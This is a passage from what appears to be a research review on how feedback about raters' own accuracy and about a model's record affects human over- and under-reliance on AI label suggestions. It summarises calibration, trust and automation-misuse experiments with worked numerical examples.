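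The trial would have to be fairly large. With 60 people in each of four groups, Mishra and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3.7 points on accuracy. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice that of an average effect, and detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many people. With 60 raters per group and w around 0.60, a test block with four model-error items per rater could reliably detect only interactions of about 18 points or more, compared with about 8 points or more with 20 such items. Both figures are optimistic because they ignore differences in skill between raters and in difficulty between items.

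There seems to be no published trial of this kind among people who check AI-generated labels. Some of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed come from experiments with feedback. People who judged beer and book reviews, for example, learned after each one whether they had been right. But the comparison was between people with and without AI advice, so it can't show what effect the feedback had.

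## Feedback on the rater's own accuracy and confidence

Feedback on items with known labels can change how much raters rely on AI suggestions by changing what they believe about their own skill. Raters who learn that they have overestimated their skill have reason to defer to the model more often, or less often if they have underestimated it. This can happen even if they learn nothing about the model's reliability, although feedback often shows that too.

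### How beliefs about one's own skill affect reliance

Suppose a rater has to label the football post before seeing the AI suggestion. They choose "not hate speech" and say they are 80% sure. The model then suggests "hate speech" with 70% confidence. If both confidence figures are accurate, the two labels are equally common, and the rater's errors are unrelated to the model's, the rater should go with the more confident answer, which here is their own.

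Now suppose the rater's results on items with known answers show that they are right only 60% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. The chance that the rater is right and the model wrong is 0.60 × 0.30, or 0.18. The chance that the model is right and the rater wrong is 0.40 × 0.70, or 0.28. When the two disagree, the rater is right only 39% of the time (0.18 out of 0.46). If the rater really were right 80% of the time, that figure would be 63%. A rater who learns this should say 60% next time and accept the model's suggestion.

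An underconfident rater might report 60% confidence but be right 80% of the time. When this rater disagrees with the model, they think they have a 39% chance of being right, but the true figure is 63%. Feedback should encourage them to keep their own answer in these cases.

The overconfident rater was right about the football post, and a more accurate view of their own skill would have made them give up the right answer. Deferring would still make raters right more often over many such posts, but raters who know only their average accuracy cannot tell that this post is an exception.

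*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) starts from the same two risks: highly confident people may ignore correct AI predictions, and people with little confidence may follow incorrect ones. It examines how much the joint performance of people and AI could improve if a system deliberately shifted people's confidence. Calibration feedback is a more transparent way to shift confidence, because raters see their own results and draw their own conclusions.

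### Measuring confidence calibration

Researchers often measure confidence calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a person's answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

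Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A score of 0 means confidence matched accuracy in every bin. The table shows invented results for a rater who labelled 100 known posts.

| Posts | Average confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 70% | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| 30 | 80% | 70% | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 20 | 95% | 75% | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 |

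The ECE is 0.12. The rater was too unsure about half of the 100 posts, where they should defer less, and too sure about the other half, where they should defer more. A message with only their average confidence (73%) and overall accuracy (71%) would suggest that they judged their own accuracy almost perfectly.

The ECE needs many answers to be reliable. If a perfectly calibrated rater gives 20 answers, spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, their ECE will average about 0.16 by chance alone. This matters less when researchers compare large groups that answered the same number of items, but an organisation should not tell a rater that they are badly calibrated on the basis of 20 answers.

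### Training people's confidence before they work with an AI

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether better confidence calibration improves reliance. In its three studies, crowdworkers read eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and the researchers chose cases on which its confidence closely matched its accuracy. Like label review, the task had two possible answers and a recorded correct one, but the crowdworkers didn't have to apply a rulebook.

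In the first study, 94 people gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%, saw the model's prediction and then made a final decision. The model was right on 15 of the 20 cases. People with a higher ECE rejected more correct predictions and accepted more wrong ones (correlations of 0.40 and 0.34). This fits the mechanism, but differences in skill could produce the same pattern. People who are bad at the task and don't know it will have a high ECE and also make more mistakes of every kind.

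About half of these participants also saw the model's confidence in each prediction. They accepted fewer wrong predictions than the others but also rejected more right ones, and their accuracy was not significantly different. Seeing the model's uncertainty seems to have made them more sceptical in general.

The second study compared three ways of improving people's confidence calibration. Its 241 participants worked without AI so that AI advice could not affect the results. The table compares each method with no intervention.

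| Method | What participants did | Confidence calibration | Accuracy | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Said what might favour the other answer and why they might be wrong | Better | Higher | More complex and mentally demanding |
| Thinking in bets | Bet up to 10 coins on each answer, from a balance of 200 coins worth $1 | No significant change | Higher | Hard to use where betting would be inappropriate |
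| Calibration status feedback | Completed 20 extra cases with feedback before the main task | Better | Higher | Takes extra time and needs cases with known answers |

After each extra case, participants saw the right answer and a verdict on their confidence ("match", "over-confident" or "under-confident"). Each verdict added a coloured block to a status bar. At the end, a summary gave the share of each verdict, the participant's accuracy and average confidence, and a sentence such as "you tend to be over-confident". Below it, a chart compared confidence with accuracy in five bins, next to a chart of perfect calibration.

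The verdicts on single cases can mislead. The interface called an answer under-confident if it was right but the participant's confidence was low. If 60% counts as low, someone who says 60% and is right 60% of the time has perfectly calibrated confidence but would be called under-confident on six answers out of ten. The final chart can correct this impression, but with 20 cases in five bins, each point is based on about four answers.

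Participants who received no help had the least accurate confidence, but they thought it was more appropriate than the feedback and think-the-opposite groups thought theirs was. Raters may therefore be poor judges of whether they need this kind of feedback.

Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their third study because it had improved confidence calibration without making the work more unpleasant, and because they had plenty of cases with known answers. This time, 117 people worked with the AI and saw its confidence. Of these, 57 first went through the feedback session, and the other 60 only did demonstration cases. Everyone gave a first answer before seeing the AI's answer.

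Participants who had received feedback had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). When they disagreed with the model, they were also more likely to go with whichever of the two was more confident, as the mechanism predicts. They rejected fewer of the model's correct predictions than the other group, so under-reliance fell. Over-reliance did not change significantly.

### Why under-reliance fell and over-reliance did not

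The lower rate of under-reliance doesn't prove that people became better at using advice. Ma and colleagues counted a case as under-reliance whenever the model was right and the person's final answer was wrong. Participants who had received feedback also gave more accurate first answers, before they saw the model's prediction. These were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, whereas the other group's first answers were no better than the model's. Someone who gets more cases right on their own will reject fewer right predictions even if they treat the model's advice as before.

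A stricter measure counts only the cases where the first answer differed from the model's. On these cases, the two groups' final answers did not differ significantly in accuracy. The feedback group's final answers were slightly more accurate than its first answers, but not significantly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from better first answers.

It is also unclear what improved those first answers. The feedback group had practised on 20 more cases than the other group and had seen the right answer to each, so they may have learned who tends to earn more than $50,000. Or thinking about their confidence may have made them more careful. In the second study, the other two methods also raised accuracy, without showing participants any extra answers. To separate these explanations, the comparison group would have to do the same 20 cases without feedback.

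The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on over-reliance. The model was right on 75% of the 20 cases, so each person saw only five wrong predictions, and a single decision changed their rate of over-reliance by 20 percentage points.

There is also reason to expect little improvement. Following the more confident party works well when the model is confident and right, or unsure and wrong. The feedback group made fewer errors than the other group in these cases, but significantly more when the model was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the AI's confidence is accurate before training people to compare it with their own. They also argue that well-calibrated models will produce more cases where the strategy helps than where it hurts. That is a good argument about total accuracy, but a platform also relies on its raters to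 catch the model's high-confidence errors.

### Correcting people who overrate or underrate themselves

If feedback works by correcting people's views of themselves, it should affect overconfident and underconfident people differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people, focusing on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it.

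Participants answered sets of six multiple-choice questions, each about the logic of a short argument. After answering each question, they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. Someone who estimated five but had three right overestimated by two.

Between the two sets, everyone answered four more questions, and some participants, chosen at random, received feedback on them. The feedback showed the correct answer alongside the participant's final choice and the AI's advice. If the participant had chosen wrongly, it also explained why the correct answer was right and theirs was wrong. He and colleagues added these explanations because people who are too sure of their own judgement may not believe a correct answer given without a reason. A rater who disagrees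 with an expert's label on a disputed post might react the same way.

People who overestimated their performance relied on the AI less, which hurt their results. The feedback made people's estimates of their own performance much more accurate, but its effect on reliance was less certain. He and colleagues report that participants who had overestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately, but also describe the improvement in reliance and performance as limited and not statistically significant.

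After the feedback, appropriate reliance and performance fell significantly among participants who had underestimated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done gave them an illusion of superiority over the AI. The feedback also showed them the AI's mistakes, and the AI was wrong on two of the four practice questions, a higher error rate than in the rest of the experiment. Some participants may therefore have come to trust themselves more and others to trust the AI less, but the experiment's design can't separate these effects.

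Chance could also explain part of this result. People who scored unusually well on the first six questions were more likely to have underestimated their scores, and some of them had just been lucky. They would tend to do worse on the next six with or without feedback. Similarly, some of the people who overestimated their scores had been unlucky and would tend to improve. Comparisons of the same people before and after feedback are vulnerable to this problem, especially when luck can greatly affect the scores, as it can with only six questions.

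Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that more accurate self-assessment always improves decisions. People who underestimated themselves initially relied on the AI more appropriately than people who judged themselves accurately. Underestimating themselves may have helped them by making them take the AI's advice seriously.

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping* builds on the work of Ma and colleagues. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses the results of Ma and colleagues and of He and colleagues, but does not repeat either experiment. It concludes that AI doesn't simply make people overconfident, and that the direction of the error depends on the task, how the AI presents its answer and what people already believed about their skills.

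Some people's confidence may also need little correction. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who were more confident in themselves beforehand were also more accurate, and seeing the AI's advice didn't change this relationship. The advice raised accuracy regardless of participants' confidence in themselves or in the AI. An organisation could therefore measure how well its raters' confidence matches their accuracy before paying for training to improve it.

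### Better judgement or a different level of confidence

A rater who learns that they are right less often than they thought can lower their confidence on every item. But to decide which suggestions to reject, they need to be more confident on the items they get right than on those they get wrong. Psychologists call this ability metacognitive sensitivity, and feedback may not improve it.

*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) tested this in a much simpler task without AI. In the first experiment, 443 people saw a grid of 49 letters for half a second, decided whether it contained more Xs or more Os, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half learned after each of 330 trials whether they had been right.

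Feedback made no difference to how well people could tell the two kinds of grid apart. Their discrimination score (d′), which here measures how well they distinguished Xs from Os, not right suggestions from wrong ones, was 1.79 with feedback and 1.80 without it. The data favoured the hypothesis of no difference in discrimination by a factor of about nine, which is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone. Metacognitive sensitivity did not improve either.

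Participants who got feedback were less likely to have a strong preference for answering "X" or "O", although the difference was barely significant on one test and narrowly missed significance on another. This change appeared within the first 30 trials. Feedback also made people's confidence match their skill more closely. Among participants who got feedback, those who were better at the task tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.27), whereas the correlation was practically zero in the group without feedback.

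Neither of these improvements carried over to a second task, in which the same people judged whether a grid contained more red or more blue circles and nobody received feedback. The tasks were almost identical apart from what people had to look for. If the same is true of labelling, feedback on hate speech labels would not improve a rater's confidence calibration when they move to medical misinformation.

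A second experiment tested whether people needed more time to benefit from feedback. It lasted seven days, and the 60 participants in the final analysis completed 3,500 trials each. Feedback still improved neither discrimination nor metacognitive sensitivity. Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helps people adjust their strategy but does not directly strengthen their perception.

This may underestimate what feedback can do for raters. Someone who sees letters for half a second can't learn a rule that makes the next grid easier, but a rater who learns that insults against football fans don't count as hate speech can apply that rule to the next post about a rival club. In Beck's experiment with emission figures, people most often missed errors that broke a rule in the instructions, and feedback could teach them those rules. The improved first answers in the income task also suggest that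 people can learn from feedback when there is something to learn.

The distinction still matters for reliance. Suppose a rater is right on 70% of posts but says they are 90% sure about every one. After feedback, they say 70% every time, and their ECE falls from 0.20 to 0. They then work with a model that always shows 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. If the rater follows whichever of the two is more confident, they would accept every suggestion they disagree with, whereas without the feedback they would have rejected them all.

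Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the final labels are now identical to the model's. Under-reliance falls to zero and over-reliance rises to 100%. The feedback has corrected the rater's overconfidence, but it has also effectively made them a rubber-stamper who reads each post but never acts on their own view. To avoid this, the rater would need to know which of their answers are more trustworthy than the model's.

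### When people see their results and carry on as before

Feedback can also fail to change reliance. Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, recruited 900 people with at least two years' experience of hiring. Each participant chose between two job candidates 20 times and predicted how well both would perform. They saw the candidates' scores for cognitive ability, conscientiousness and an unstructured interview, and a formula for combining these scores into a prediction. The scores were already weighted, so participants only had to add three numbers to use the formula.

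Participants were randomly assigned to see how far off their own previous predictions had been, how far off the formula's had been, both or neither. In one sample message, the participant's predictions for the two candidates were off by 6 and 47 percentage points, and the formula's by 6.9 and 22.1. Thiele and colleagues expected people who saw both kinds of feedback to rely on the formula most, because they could compare their own errors with the formula's.

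Neither kind of feedback had a significant overall effect on how closely participants' choices or predictions matched the formula's, and combining them didn't help. Over the 20 decisions, people who saw no feedback on their own accuracy moved slightly away from the formula's predictions, while those who saw it did not. This was the only sign of an effect, and Thiele and colleagues describe its size as close to zero.

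The way the feedback was presented may have been part of the problem. It described one decision at a time, so participants had to keep track of whether they or the formula was doing better. Candidates' actual performance also included a large random element, so the formula's predictions were often inaccurate too. In the sample message, its prediction was slightly worse than the participant's for one candidate and much better for the other. Participants who wanted to keep trusting their intuition could find support in such results.

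Thiele and colleagues wanted people to use the aid more, whereas an organisation worried about rubber-stamping wants them to judge its suggestions. The researchers also inferred use from agreement with the formula, so their experiment provides little evidence about independent judgement. It does suggest that experienced staff will not necessarily change their habits when they see their errors next to an aid's.

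A running total would be easier to use, but a single average can hide where a rater is more or less accurate than the model. Suppose a rater is right on 90% of easy posts and 60% of hard ones, while the model is right on 75% of both. If half of the posts are easy, both score 75% overall, and the totals give the rater no reason to prefer either. With separate results for easy and hard posts, the rater could trust themselves on the easy ones and the model on the hard ones, and reach 82.5%. This works only if the rater can tell which posts are hard. It also means deferring to the model on every hard post, so the labels improve but the rater no longer provides an independent check on those posts.

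### What this feedback can do about rubber-stamping

In most of these experiments, people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. An ordinary review queue shows the AI's suggestion first and records only the final decision, so feedback to a rater who accepts every suggestion measures only the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, that rater would score 90%, even if they would be right only 75% of the time on their own.

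Confidence ratings don't solve the problem. If this rater says they are 90% sure about every post, their ECE is 0, because their confidence and the accuracy of their final decisions both match the model's accuracy. The estimates in the experiment by He and colleagues also referred to answers people gave after seeing the AI's advice, so they measured how well people judged their AI-assisted results rather than their own skill.

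Working with an AI can also distort people's confidence in their own answers. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. This shift could persist after the AI was no longer involved, and it affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. A rater who has worked with a very confident model may therefore feel sure of their own answers for no good reason. The effect was weaker when people learned straight away whether their decisions were right, so immediate feedback may help raters keep their confidence separate from the model's.

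To show raters how good their own judgement is, an organisation would have to collect some of their answers before showing them the AI's suggestion. It could do this on a sample of items whose correct labels are known and leave the rest of the queue unchanged. Raters who had overestimated their contribution would then see their real accuracy, and raters who had lost confidence might discover that they are better than they thought. This feedback is most likely to reduce rubber-stamping in the second group, because they may be accepting suggestions that they would be right to reject.

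Other raters accept suggestions because checking takes effort. They may already know how good they are, and feedback on their skill gives them no new reason to read the post. It may even give them an excuse not to, since a rater who learns that they are right 75% of the time and the model 90% can reasonably conclude that the labels would be better without their input.

But the same rater may be able to help on the posts the model gets wrong. Suppose their first answers were right on 12 of 20 such posts. Accepting every suggestion would have got all 20 wrong, so these 12 correct answers are a much better reason to read the posts than the overall score of 75%. To use this ability without overruling the model on everything else, the rater also needs to learn what kinds of posts the model tends to get wrong.

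## Feedback that shows when the model was right or wrong

Feedback on known items also shows raters the model's mistakes, so raters who get enough feedback can judge how often the model is right. They may also learn which kinds of post the model gets wrong, which is harder but much more useful.

### Overall reliability and kinds of error

Suppose a queue contains 1,000 posts, and each post can get one of two labels. In 200 of the posts, someone insults another person, and the right label depends on who the target is. The other 800 are more straightforward. The model is right on 98% of the straightforward posts and 58% of the insults, or 90% overall. A rater working alone would be right on 80% of each kind, and the rater's errors are unrelated to the model's.

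A rater who knows only the overall figure should side with the model whenever the two disagree. The chance that the model is right and the rater wrong is 0.90 × 0.20, or 0.18. The chance of the reverse is 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.08, so the model is right in 69% of disagreements. By the same calculation, the model is right in 26% of disagreements about insults, so a rater who knows about this weakness should keep their own answer there.

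| What the rater believes | What the rater does | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right 90% of the time | Accepts every suggestion | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| The model is unreliable (a false belief) | Uses their own reading of every post | 80% | 20% | 200 |
| The model is good on straightforward posts and poor on insults | Accepts suggestions on straightforward posts and uses their own reading of insults | 97% | 33% | 56 |

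The rater who distrusts the model on everything catches most of its errors but produces the worst labels. Raters' beliefs about the model's overall reliability only change how readily they accept its suggestions. They get better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones when they form beliefs about the kinds of errors it makes.

Overall reliability is easier to learn because every known item adds to the evidence. Among 20 known items drawn at random from this queue, about four would be insults, and the model would be wrong on one or two of those. The rater would then have to work out what these errors had in common, which could be the target of the insult, but also the swearing, the football topic or the length of the post.

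### How people learn from a model's record

Someone with no prior opinion of a model could estimate its reliability with a simple formula, where k is the number of times the model was right on n known items:

estimated reliability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Four right answers in a row give an estimated accuracy of 83%, and four wrong ones give 17%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that show how closely people's decisions follow a record like this.

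Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard, and students in the first two experiments got only 49% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an LLM, and gave a new answer after each conversation. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, the adviser had a record of being right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

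In the groups with feedback, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of participants in Jones and colleagues' study whose final answer to the fifth question was the adviser's.

| Experiment and adviser | Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: LLM (123 students) | Low confidence; adviser right about half the time | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
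| 2: LLM (128 students) | As in Experiment 1 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: LLM in conversation | High confidence; adviser always wrong | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: LLM in conversation | High confidence; adviser always wrong | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint from an LLM | High confidence; adviser always wrong | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint from an LLM | High confidence; adviser always wrong | No | 19% | – | 16% |
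| 4: LLM (140 people) | High confidence; adviser right about half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant (123 people) | High confidence; adviser right about half the time | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3, with 420 students, is the most important for this topic because Jones and colleagues randomly chose who received feedback. In conversations with feedback, participants followed an adviser with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the two advisers 38% and 48% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants therefore adjusted to the adviser's record only when they could see the right answers.

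Even with feedback, participants only partly adjusted to an adviser's record. In Experiment 1, 61% accepted the fifth answer from an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The fifth question was the one they felt least sure about, either among those they had originally got right or among those they had got wrong. In Experiment 3, where participants were very sure of their original answer, they did not switch to the answer of an adviser with the same record significantly more often than chance.

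The adviser's reliability was also unusually easy to learn, because the adviser was either perfect, useless or right exactly half the time, and the feedback was immediate. A rater needs far more than four items to tell a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time.

### A good record makes the next error more persuasive

In Experiment 3, the adviser's fifth answer was always false. The 67% who followed the adviser with the perfect record gave up a right answer because they had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable.

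The most extreme figure comes from Experiment 1, where an adviser with a perfect, confirmed record persuaded participants to accept a false answer 96% of the time. An adviser that had been right on two of the four earlier questions did so 71% of the time. But the 96% comes from only 24 conversations, all about questions on which participants had little confidence. In Experiment 2, where nobody received feedback, about 90% of participants accepted the adviser's fifth answer, whether it was true or false. Most of the 96% may therefore be due to the model's persuasiveness rather than its confirmed record.

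Comparing two groups in Experiment 3 gives a fairer estimate. In both groups, the adviser had a perfect record and then argued for a false answer. Of the people who received feedback, 67% accepted that answer, compared with 38% of those who did not. The planned tests did not cover this comparison, but with roughly 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 10 to 48 percentage points. Feedback that confirms a good record can apparently make people accept more of the model's next errors.

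Experiment 4 gives weaker support. Jones and colleagues found that people accepted the LLM's answer 74% of the time in a first conversation and 90% of the time after four confirmed right answers. The analysis was exploratory, and the increase was no longer clearly significant when they used a different baseline.

The participants who gave up a right answer had good reason to follow the adviser with the perfect record. By design, they had been confidently wrong on two of the first four questions, and the adviser had corrected them both times, so it had been right whenever they disagreed. Nothing in the feedback indicated that the fifth question would be different.

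The feedback also showed participants their own mistakes, so part of the 29-point difference may come from lower self-confidence, which feedback on a rater's own accuracy can also cause. In annotation, the two effects would usually occur together.

A suggested label resembles the one-line hints in Experiment 3 more than a conversation. Each hint claimed to give the correct answer but offered no reasons. When the first four hints were correct, participants followed the false fifth hint 25% of the time with feedback and 19% without it. When the first four were wrong, they followed it 6% of the time with feedback and 16% without it. Confirming a good record made much less difference with bare hints, and the 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. The risk may be greater with a review tool that displays the model's reasoning alongside its label.

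But participants had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and in Experiment 3 they were on average 95% sure of the answer the adviser challenged. A rater who sees the label "hate speech" before reading the post has not yet chosen an answer, so the low figures for hints may understate how readily people accept labels in an ordinary queue.

### Noticing mistakes without feedback

Raters could in principle learn about a model without any known items, by catching its mistakes themselves. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when participants disagreed with the adviser, they accepted 83% of its answers if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. But on the fifth question, they followed both advisers about equally often.

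Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This would also explain why early errors had no measurable effect in Beck's experiment. A rater who rejects a suggestion still doesn't know whether it was wrong, so the disagreement can count as evidence against the model only after someone establishes the correct answer.

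Bare hints made mistakes harder to notice than conversations did. When participants in Experiment 3 received no feedback and had originally chosen the other answer, they accepted true hints 25% of the time and false hints 32% of the time during the first four questions. In conversations, the corresponding rates were 81% and 48%. With only a hint, people have no argument to test and must rely on their own knowledge of the subject.

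People's opinions of the adviser were often more accurate than their decisions. Without feedback, participants in Experiment 2 thought the always-right adviser had made incorrect statements less often than the others, but they relied on all three equally. In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its final answer. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as guiding reliance without completely determining it. An organisation therefore can't use raters' reported trust in the model to judge whether feedback works.

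### Training people with failures

People's trust in the LLM was high from the start. In Experiment 4, participants sided with it in 83% of their first disagreements, before they knew anything about its record. Across the experiments, people mostly lost trust after errors and gained little after confirmed successes. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found similar initial trust in an older kind of automation in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. In three studies, students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, and at first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable.

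Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), cite these studies as evidence that even a single failure can reduce trust dramatically. They tested whether failures during training would make people check an aid more carefully. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the cause and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against system readings before ordering the repair.

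All participants heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute session how well they had detected faults. The other half trained with an aid that worked perfectly. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed the last fault. Bahner and colleagues excluded one participant who had not followed instructions.

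| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little to help people notice the first missed fault. After experiencing that failure during the test, the group with only a warning caught up with the other group. These percentages are imprecise because each group had around ten people, but the difference at the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance.

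Participants who had experienced missed alarms did not check diagnoses any more carefully than the other group. Both groups looked at about 60% of the relevant readings, and about three-quarters of each accepted the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on. A companion study from 2008 also found that failures in training led to more checking, and 21% of its participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

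So people can learn to distrust one function of an aid and not another, which is a simple version of item-specific trust. Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable, but it also means that training has to cover each kind of failure. If a platform's model both selects posts for review and suggests labels, feedback on wrong labels may not make raters look for harmful posts that the model never flagged. Similarly, raters who have only seen the model mistake harmless posts for hate speech might become wary of that label but still accept "not hate speech" without much thought. Nobody tested this in the life-support task, where the difference between a silent alarm and a wrong diagnosis was obvious, more so than the difference between two kinds of insult.

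### When checking more leads to fewer errors

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a later version of the same simulation to test whether people who have seen one wrong diagnosis are less likely to follow the next. In their second experiment, half of 88 engineering students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the beginning of the session. The aid then worked correctly for a while before it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail, 2 followed this diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

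In the groups with the longest sessions, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after it recovered, these students looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. A single failure therefore produced the kind of lasting change in behaviour that an organisation would want from feedback on model errors.

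Distrust improved decisions in this task because it led the students to check more, and checking let them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. The necessary readings always contradicted a wrong diagnosis unequivocally, and the students had trained for hours to interpret them. A rater who distrusts the model can reread a post, but this won't help if they misunderstand the rule that decides the label. Feedback would then have to teach the rule as well as show the error, as with the broken rules in Beck's experiment.

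People who checked the readings also did not always take in what they saw. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the readings that contradicted it. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the error. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the task as soon as participants had responded to the final wrong diagnosis and asked them what they had seen. Five of the 11 people who had accepted it had opened every necessary reading, but four of those five could not report the information correctly. Three remembered a normal gas flow when it had been much too low.

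Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". In a labelling tool, a rater doing this would open each post, scroll to the end and accept the suggestion. Judging by clicks and reading time, the rater would seem more careful after feedback, even though their judgement hadn't improved. The lack of improvement would be visible on model-error items, where the rater would still accept the wrong labels.

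### Showing the model's record next to the rater's own

An organisation could show raters a running record of when the model was right or wrong, so that they don't have to remember individual outcomes. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested such a record as one of six kinds of decision support, with 18 people in each group. Participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, each one first alone, then after seeing an AI's suggestion, and then with the additional support. For one group, the support was a chart of the AI's performance over time alongside the participant's own.

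Over-reliance was common before any additional support appeared, with participants across all six groups giving up 94 of their 203 right answers when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Chen and colleagues found that the chart increased a measure of engagement, but its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). The abstract nevertheless lists the chart among the features that significantly improved accuracy. The accuracy result also combines questions the AI got right with questions it got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the chart reduced over-reliance.

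The effect on trust is also unclear. Trust fell in this group, but the p-value is 0.032 (significant) in the results table and 0.099 (not significant) in the text. Either the table or the text seems to have swapped the figures for this group and the group that answered AI-generated questions.

With 18 people in the group, the experiment could not have detected a modest benefit. The chart showed overall performance but not where the person or the AI tended to be wrong. The feedback in Thiele's hiring experiment also lacked this detail, and it barely changed how much professionals relied on a formula.

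### When the model is usually right

In most of these experiments, the adviser or aid was wrong far more often than a good labelling model would be. Jones's unreliable advisers were wrong either half the time or every time, and Bahner's aid missed two of ten faults in training. In an ordinary queue, the feedback might mostly show raters that the model was right.

If a model is right 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of being right on four random known items in a row. At 98% accuracy, the chance is 92%. Many raters would therefore start by seeing a perfect record from the model, as did the participants who later accepted false answers most readily. Even after 20 known items, 12% of raters would have seen no errors from the 90% model and 67% none from the 98% model, unless the organisation deliberately included a higher proportion of model errors than the queue contains.

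The raters who happened to see an error might react too strongly. In the life-support task, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from a single failure. If a labelling model is wrong on one item in 20, raters could see the next error at about the time their trust had recovered from the last. Their reduced trust would be useful if it kept them reading carefully, but harmful if it instead led them to reject more correct suggestions, which outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

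The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues comes closest to these conditions, because some groups saw 20 correct diagnoses before the final error. In those groups, 2 of the 22 students who had seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 22 who had not. In the groups that saw only five correct diagnoses, 0 of the 22 students who had seen an early failure followed it, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. Almost all of the protection in the combined results therefore comes from the groups with the shorter interval. The numbers are too small to prove that the protection fades, and the more thorough checking did last through the longer sessions. But these results provide little evidence that one early failure still prevents errors after a long run of correct suggestions.

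Outcomes are also much less visible in annotation. In the life-support task, a wrong repair left the warning light on, so students could discover the aid's mistake. A rater who accepts a wrong label sees the next post, with no sign of the mistake. Raters may learn that the model was wrong only from known items, and a person who labels thousands of posts a week might see only a few of them.

The wording of the feedback could therefore matter a great deal. A message such as "the model was right on 19 of your 20 known items" is accurate, but it mainly gives raters a reason to stop checking. The organisation could instead show the error, the rule that the model broke, and how often the model fails on similar posts. For the football post, the rater might learn that the model has been wrong on 42% of insults where the label depends on the target, and that they should check who the target is. None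 of the experiments here compared this kind of message with a simple record. The support for it comes from the arithmetic of the 1,000 posts and from evidence that people can distrust one function of an aid without distrusting the rest.

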